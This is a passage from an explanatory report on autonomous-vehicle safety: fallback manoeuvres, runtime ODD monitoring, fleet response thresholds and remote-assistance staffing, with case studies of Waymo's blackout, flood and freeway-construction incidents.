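A car reaches a minimal risk condition through a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) warn in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the manoeuvre can itself be unsafe. In an earlier study, some of them simulated a car that loses its remote connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that braking this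 way could be unsafe.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a real case in which a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled to the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. It should have stayed where it was, even though pulling over is often sensible.

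In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice and the car continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person controls some or all of the steering and braking over a network. If the connection drops while a remote operator is guiding a car through roadworks that its own software can't handle, that software is not designed to stop the car safely in those conditions. Brettin and colleagues are therefore concerned about using either method to take a car beyond its ODD. They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system on board can carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection.

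### Restricting the ODD while driving

A car with a damaged sensor may still be safe in easier conditions. Colwell's 2018 thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that the car keep a representation of its ODD in software and shrink it to match its remaining capabilities. For instance, if a fault cut the detection range to 40 metres, the car in the calculation above could continue on roads where it can drive at 50 km/h but would have to avoid faster ones.

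Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe how the design by Colwell and colleagues works:

1. Health monitors report the condition of the car's components.
2. A manager uses these reports to work out the restricted domain.
3. Another monitor checks whether the car is operating within it.
4. A supervisor selects the driving mode, which may be an emergency manoeuvre.

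Colwell's proof of concept, built as part of work on the University of Waterloo's research vehicle, showed that the approach was viable, but a developer would still have to measure how much risk it removes. Nolte and colleagues note that the design did not specify how the driving software should use the monitoring results to make decisions. They add that decisions such as changing lanes can take seconds, so a car may need a separate, faster fallback for critical errors.

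Colwell's restrictions depend on what the car can do, so a change in scenario frequencies would not trigger them. But an operator could use the same mechanism after a frequency alarm by sending every car a temporary rule against routes with unlit signals.

### Planning with a way out

A fallback is useful only if the car can still reach it when the alarm comes. A drone over a busy road can't land safely, however quickly its monitor detects a fault. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, address this with model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short distance ahead and revises the plan at every step. Their planner calculates two plans at once:

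- The normal plan pursues the task using a learned vision system.
- The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable if the vision system fails. It must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can remain safe without vision, such as being parked in a field.

Both plans begin with the same action, so if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the machine can follow the rest of the fallback plan it has already calculated.

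In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road, with safe landing areas on both sides. It slowed down and kept the near side within reach until it found a way to reach the far side. A drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed crash-landed in the road. The drone simulations assumed a perfect monitor.

Sinha and colleagues tested a realistic monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They had trained the aircraft's vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. With a permitted failure probability of 10%, they observed no runway departures. Over 80% of the stops prevented a failure, and the rest were unnecessary.

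The probability of missing a vision failure is at most

δ + 1/(m + 1) + D

where δ is the chosen risk tolerance, m is the number of calibration runs with a vision failure, and D is the total variation distance between the conditions at failure in calibration and in service. With δ = 0.05 and 50 such runs, the bound is 7% if conditions have not changed. If D is 0.14, it rises to 21%. The monitor that triggers the fallback can therefore become less reliable after a shift as well.

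### Excluding trips or suspending service

For a fleet, the natural response to a costly class that has become common is to avoid it. If the operator keeps a share k_i of the trips in class i, expected cost becomes

J = Σ k_i q_i c_i / Σ k_i q_i

where q_i is the new frequency and c_i the mean cost. The division is necessary because the remaining frequencies have to add up to 1 again. The table applies this to the changed city.

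| Trips excluded | Share of trips lost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.0141 |
| Half of those past unlit signals | 5% | 0.0107 |
| All of those past unlit signals | 10% | 0.0068 |
| All of those through roadworks | 12% | 0.0120 |

Excluding half of the trips past unlit signals leaves the service over its budget of 0.010. The operator has to exclude about 59% of those trips to get back within budget. Excluding roadworks would lose more trips and still leave the service over budget.

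Before a trip starts, the operator also has to know which signals are dark. If the power company's outage map shows only half of them, the fleet can avoid only that half, and expected cost stays at 0.0107. If the fleet rerouted passengers instead of refusing them, expected cost would be 0.0091 with every detour through roadworks and 0.0063 with every detour through ordinary traffic.

In practice, exclusions also move trips from one kind of road to another. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, and that the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide. Its cars continued to operate, mainly on local roads. An operator in this position should recalculate expected cost for the new mix of roads.

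Suspending the whole service makes sense when the operator can't identify or avoid the source of the danger. For example, the average safety cost might rise in every class after a software update. The cars already on the road would still need somewhere safe to stop.

### How strong should the evidence be?

A fleet operator can weigh losses in the same way as a car that forecasts an ODD exit. Let p be the probability that the shift is real, w the extra loss per day from waiting if it is, and f the loss per day from responding to a false alarm. The operator should respond when

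p × w > (1 − p) × f, or p > f/(f + w)

The losses must be in the same unit, so somebody has to judge how many refused trips are worth accepting to prevent one breach. Suppose that unrestricted service in the changed city causes £50,000 of harm a day that either closing the worst-affected districts or suspending the fleet would prevent. Closing the districts loses 500 trips a day at £20 each, and suspension loses all 2,000. The loss from waiting, w, is the harm prevented minus the cost of the response.

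| Response | f | w | Respond when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the worst districts | £10,000 | £40,000 | 20% |
| Suspend the fleet | £40,000 | £10,000 | 80% |

The operator can apply this rule using the evidence from the sequential test on scenario frequencies. When the test uses a single suspected mix, its evidence is a likelihood ratio, so multiplying the prior odds of a shift by the evidence gives the current odds. If the operator initially gave the shift a 1% chance, the evidence must reach about 25 to justify closing districts and about 400 to justify suspension. In the changed city, reaching these levels would take an average of about 27 and 51 trips, respectively.

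This calculation treats trips as independent. If the operator counts district-days instead, the two thresholds are about nine district-days apart, which is most of a day in a city with ten districts. During that time, the operator can close the worst districts and keep collecting evidence in the others.

### Why returning needs a different threshold

With a single threshold, small changes in the evidence could make the operator close and reopen districts repeatedly. Suppose each closure or reopening costs £5,000 for rerouting cars and informing passengers, and the operator reviews the decision daily. Closing the districts is then worthwhile when p is above 30%, and reopening them is worthwhile when p is below 10%. Between those values, the operator should leave the districts as they are.

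Sensor errors create the same problem inside a vehicle. The invented robotaxi warns when measured visibility falls below 200 metres, and its sensor can be off by up to 20 metres either way. In steady fog, if the true visibility is 210 metres, readings could range from 190 to 230 metres, so the car could repeatedly stop and restart. If it resumes only when the reading exceeds 240 metres, steady fog can't make it both stop and restart.

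Some designs rely on a person to restore normal operation after an alarm. In Aniculaesei and colleagues' delivery vehicle, only the safety driver can release the emergency stop. Sinha and colleagues' planner has no procedure for returning to normal operation after a fallback.

A fleet's response to an alarm can also remove the evidence the operator needs. If cars avoid every unlit signal, the number of trips past unlit signals falls to zero even though the power supply has not improved. The operator should therefore keep classifying all the trips passengers request, including those it refuses or reroutes, and check them against the power company's records.

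### When every car needs the fallback at once

A stopped car can endanger other people. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the figure to 74, according to Koopman and Widen. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these cases harmed a person, but they delayed responders and distracted them from emergencies. A safety metric that counts only breaches of a protective distance would be 0 for a car that stops safely in front of a fire engine, so the operator needs to measure obstruction separately.

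Stops can also cause breaches, for instance when another vehicle swerves around the stopped car. If the invented robotaxis stopped at every unlit signal in the changed city, the service would be within budget only if fewer than about 38 stops in 1,000 led to a breach.

Fallback capacity is another limit. Suppose the invented fleet has 100 cars and makes 150 trips an hour in the evening, and every trip through roadworks or past an unlit signal produces one request for remote assistance. Two staff members each take an average of five minutes per request, so together they can handle 24 an hour. Under the certified profile, 8% of trips need help, or 12 an hour. In the changed city, 22% do, or 33 an hour, so the queue grows by nine cars an hour. After three hours, 27 cars are waiting, and the last will wait more than an hour.

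Waits become long even before requests exceed capacity. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the average wait when requests arrive at random and their durations vary.

| Requests per hour | Staff | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 minutes |
| 20 | 2 | 11 minutes |
| 22 | 2 | 26 minutes |
| 33 | 2 | Grows without limit |
| 33 | 4 | 1.6 minutes |

The operator could double the staff, or reduce the number of trips to about 55 an hour, which would bring requests back to 12.

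A blackout is harder to plan for because many requests arrive together. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study how many remote staff a fleet needs when requests come in batches. If 20 of the invented cars needed help at the same moment and each request took five minutes, two members of staff could handle them all within an hour, but the last car would wait 45 minutes for help to begin. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco exposed this weakness in Waymo's remote support.

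*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an extreme case, in which automated systems do all the driving in the United States and every vehicle needs help at once. The 19,072 remote drivers would receive 147,000 requests, or nearly eight each.

An event that makes many cars request help can also cut them off from it. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that became stranded when a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile network. Waiting also drains a car's battery. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that in July 2026 idling Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco holiday traffic and blocked the road for hours. An operator should therefore test its fallbacks with many cars using them at once, and with the network down.

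### Evidence for resuming normal service

The hypothetical operator could first seek approval for a restricted service that avoids all unlit signals. The expected cost of this service would be 0.0068. If the certification results for the other three classes are still valid, the 95% upper bound on that cost is about 0.0086, which is within budget. Approval would depend on whether the fleet can identify and avoid those signals.

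To lift the restriction, the operator needs new estimates of the class costs. Suppose engineers improve the controller so that its true mean cost at unlit signals falls from 0.080 to 0.020. Expected cost in the changed city would then be 0.0081. If the old results for the other classes still apply, the operator would need about 520 new trips past unlit signals to have an even chance of getting a 95% upper bound within budget. If the update might have changed driving in every class, the operator would need about 6,000 trips across the whole mix. The operator should run these trips on a closed track, in a validated simulator or with safety drivers, and spread them across many junctions and outages.

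The operator also needs a revised profile. Engineers have to decide from records of requested trips and outages whether unlit signals will remain at 10% of trips, return to 2%, or vary with the season. If they can't tell, they could ask the authority to approve the controller for a range of mixes.

The renewed certificate should state the software version, the new frequencies and class costs, and any remaining restrictions. When service resumes, the operator should restart the sequential tests with the new profile and set their evidence back to 1. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If each certificate has a 1% limit on that chance, the total over five certificates could be as high as 5%, so an operator that expects frequent renewals should set a stricter limit for each one.

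## What have robotaxi fleets shown?

The best-documented cases come from Waymo, whose driverless cars had trouble with dark traffic signals, flooded roads and freeway construction zones in 2025 and 2026. The company's public filings on these episodes don't include a cost budget, a mean cost for any scenario class, or the scenario frequencies assumed at approval, so we can't tell from these cases whether a certificate held. The cases do show which kind of change occurred, how much warning the company had, and how well its fallbacks worked.

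### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the confirmation requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

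Waymo (2026) gave the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12 pm | Some signals go dark, and cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
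| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the removal of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the Commission defines as stops of at least two minutes by a car that can't proceed without outside help. Together, these stops lasted at least 53 hours. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Some accounts of the blackout mistake the number of stops for the number of cars and mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

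Waymo also pointed out that some long stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. Even if all the long stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been at most about 23 for every 100 dark signals crossed.

This was a shift in scenario frequency. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark signals, and they usually could, but dark signals had suddenly become common. Reweighting the old average loss for each scenario class by the new frequencies would still have underestimated the problem, because a car's chance of a long wait depended on how many other cars were sending help requests.

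Suppose a car at a dark signal has a 1% chance of blocking the road for two minutes when remote staff are keeping up, and a 20% chance when they are overloaded. If trips past dark signals rise from 2% to 10% of the total and this overloads the staff, blockages rise from 2 to 200 per 10,000 trips. Applying the old 1% rate to the new share of trips would predict only 10.

### Five hours of warning

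Traffic signals began to go dark about five hours before the surge in requests. A monitor that counted dark signals could have detected the change that afternoon, but one that tracked waiting times could not have raised an alarm until the waits grew. An early alarm would not have shown how long the outage would last, however, and the power company's estimates for restoring service were too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it did not cancel trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations.

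Past experience with the confirmation protocol may also have been misleading, because it came from a smaller fleet making fewer simultaneous requests. At the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer said that the protocol dated from an early stage of deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

City officials described more serious problems than Waymo did. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the Department of Emergency Management, said that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. Mayor Daniel Lurie told Axios that he called Waymo's chief executive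 and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately, and that the company complied (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

Critics drew different lessons from the blackout. Philip Koopman, co-author of the Positive Trust Balance proposal, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard that a stopped car must meet. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for regulation of remote assistance, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

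Waymo told the Commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the Commission's new rules needed to address. That argument is much stronger for a single car than for the fleet. Waiting for confirmation is cautious at one junction, but hundreds of cars doing so can obstruct traffic across a city.

### What Waymo changed after the blackout

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The alert is a simple scenario-frequency monitor, although it counts requests for help, not dark signals. The company had also created a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there would need less confirmation. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled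 robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

The second change could weaken the first. Cars send fewer requests in a region once Waymo marks it, so the alert becomes less useful for judging whether conditions there are getting worse. Counting dark signals directly would avoid this.

It also removes a human check. Remote staff had confirmed some of the 7,000 crossings in December, so those crossings are weaker evidence of how safely the cars cross alone. An assessor would want to know how many crossings staff confirmed and how often they told the car to wait.

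Staffing is harder to assess. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The company said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but it did not tell supervisors how many people it had hired. A state law required robotaxi companies, by July 2026, to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

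### Driving into floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going, but nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

An ODD would naturally exclude water too deep to drive through, and by that standard the car was leaving its domain. The car had detected the danger but its controller responded wrongly, so a better ODD monitor would not necessarily have helped. Counting scenarios would not have helped either, because a single deep flood is enough to cause a loss of control.

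Waymo narrowed its permitted operating conditions the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to avoid places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Four days later its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them and had already applied the restrictions, so the recall did not involve returning cars to a manufacturer.

In the earlier formula for injuries per trip, p × c × h, these restrictions reduced p, the exposure to floods, but not c, the chance that a car would behave dangerously if it still met one. In May, a car in Atlanta entered a flooded road before any official flood alert, so restrictions based on alerts could not have kept it out. Waymo then paused service in several cities.

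Reducing c requires a change to the driving software. Waymo said in its recall report that the final remedy was still in development. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo that the report did not describe the remedy and that it had to file an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has since completed the remedy.

### Stopping in front of floodwater

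During the San Francisco floods of 18 November 2026, by contrast, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that this happened at about 10:20 am and that the car blocked one of the few passable lanes, making a traffic jam worse. One passenger wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half as it met flooded streets, and that he could no longer reach support, he guessed because too many people were calling at once.

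New software may not be why the cars stopped, because the April defect concerned faster roads and the cars may already have stopped for water on slower city streets. The floods do show that a fallback that causes only a small delay at an occasional puddle can work badly when puddles are everywhere, since a car that pulls over ten times on one trip leaves its passenger stranded in a storm. Each stop may have been a sensible response to a possible ODD exit, while the number of stops reflected a sharp rise in how often cars met water.

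Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in an online register of incidents. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but it does not improve each car's ability to drive through a flooded city. The same entry puts the suspension at about 11 am, some 40 minutes after the Oak Street car blocked traffic.

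Waymo stopped earlier for the next storm. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the company agreed to suspend its San Francisco service because of expected heavy rain and king tides, which are unusually high tides. The pause began at 4 am on 23 November and had no end date (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

This keeps cars from driving into water or stopping in front of it, but it also prevents every trip they could have completed on dry streets. It therefore suits a city with a few severe storms a year better than one with frequent heavy rain.

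### Freeway construction zones

In the third episode, cars drove into closed parts of freeways. The table combines events from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with a later one from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone |
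| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 5 November | Route 101, near Burlingame | 3 | Entered an active closure |

Waymo's explanation for the April and May events suggests a controller defect. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closures. In the Bay Area, they failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A closed lane is also outside the area where a car should drive, so these were ODD exits that the cars either missed or handled badly. The recall report does not suggest that construction had become more common.

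Road authorities had planned the Phoenix closures in advance, so Waymo could have marked them on its maps before any car arrived. In the Bay Area, the cones were a warning, but the cars drove between them. An accurate closure map would help with the Phoenix problem, but the Bay Area problem also requires better driving software.

The events also came in clusters. The cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next one to arrive may well misread it too. Like trips affected by a single power cut, such entries are not independent evidence. If the cars arrive far enough apart, the operator can prevent later entries by closing the road on its map after the first.

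### Two restrictions and a recall

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures. It restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area events. On 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began updating their software on 16 June, started to resume freeway service on 25 June, and finished updating every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

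The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which helps even when recognition is imperfect because a slower car has more time to stop for a worker. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered a zone.

Just over four months after freeway service began to resume, three Waymo cars entered the closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that "recurring incursions" into active construction zones posed an imminent hazard, and that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions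 (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

Waymo responded that the Burlingame event caused no injuries or collisions and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". It then paused freeway service in all five metropolitan areas that had it, including three outside California.

### Did the software update work?

The November entries show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they don't show whether it reduced the failure rate. To determine that, an assessor would need to know how many construction zones the cars encountered before and after the update, and Waymo's recall report does not include those numbers.

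Suppose the cars met 2,000 zones before the update and 20,000 afterwards. With 13 entries before and three after, the failure rate would have fallen from 65 to 1.5 per 10,000 zones. If they met only about 460 zones afterwards, the rate would not have fallen. Waymo's description of isolated incidents fits the first case, and the DMV's concern about recurrence is much more serious in the second.

Even a large improvement might not satisfy the DMV, because people work on foot in construction zones and a single collision could kill someone. Its decision resembles setting a separate limit for one class of scenario. To reopen the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a timetable.

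In earlier disputes, Waymo has pointed to its overall crash record. Potter reports that the company claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers, and an 82% reduction in crashes that cause injury. These figures are evidence about whether the service as a whole is safer than human driving, but construction zones could make up a tiny share of the miles, so the service could have this record and still be unsafe around road workers. The 16 entries into construction zones also don't show that the service as a whole is dangerous.

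The crash record also leaves out the obstruction in San Francisco. A cost budget that included it would need an agreed way to weigh a 40-minute ambulance delay against a collision.

### Evidence from other operators

Little evidence is available for comparing how different companies' vehicles handled the blackout. A Tesla representative told the Commission that the company's cars continued without interruption. Those cars had human drivers on board, and Tesla was not operating autonomous vehicles in California at the time, so their performance does not show that Tesla's software could have handled the blackout alone.

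Zoox, another robotaxi company, was running a small invitation-only service in the city, according to Smart Cities Dive. When the judge asked at the January conference whether the outage had affected its cars, Zoox's lawyer said the company needed more time to answer. Even if Zoox's cars had no problems during the outage, their record would be hard to compare with Waymo's, because a small fleet sends fewer requests for help and is less likely to overwhelm the staff who answer them.

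Outsiders also have trouble getting basic figures. At the same conference, Waymo's lawyer argued that even the number of stoppages was a trade secret, because competitors could combine it with a map of the dark traffic signals to work out how heavily Waymo was using its fleet. Waymo published the number voluntarily three weeks later. According to SFCTA, the company still declined at the supervisors' hearing in March to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

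A fair comparison would need every company to report how many dark traffic signals its cars met, how often they requested help, how long they waited and which roads they blocked. A legal scholar quoted by Smart Cities Dive proposes that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. If every company faced the same simulated blackout, regulators could compare their responses without waiting for another real blackout.
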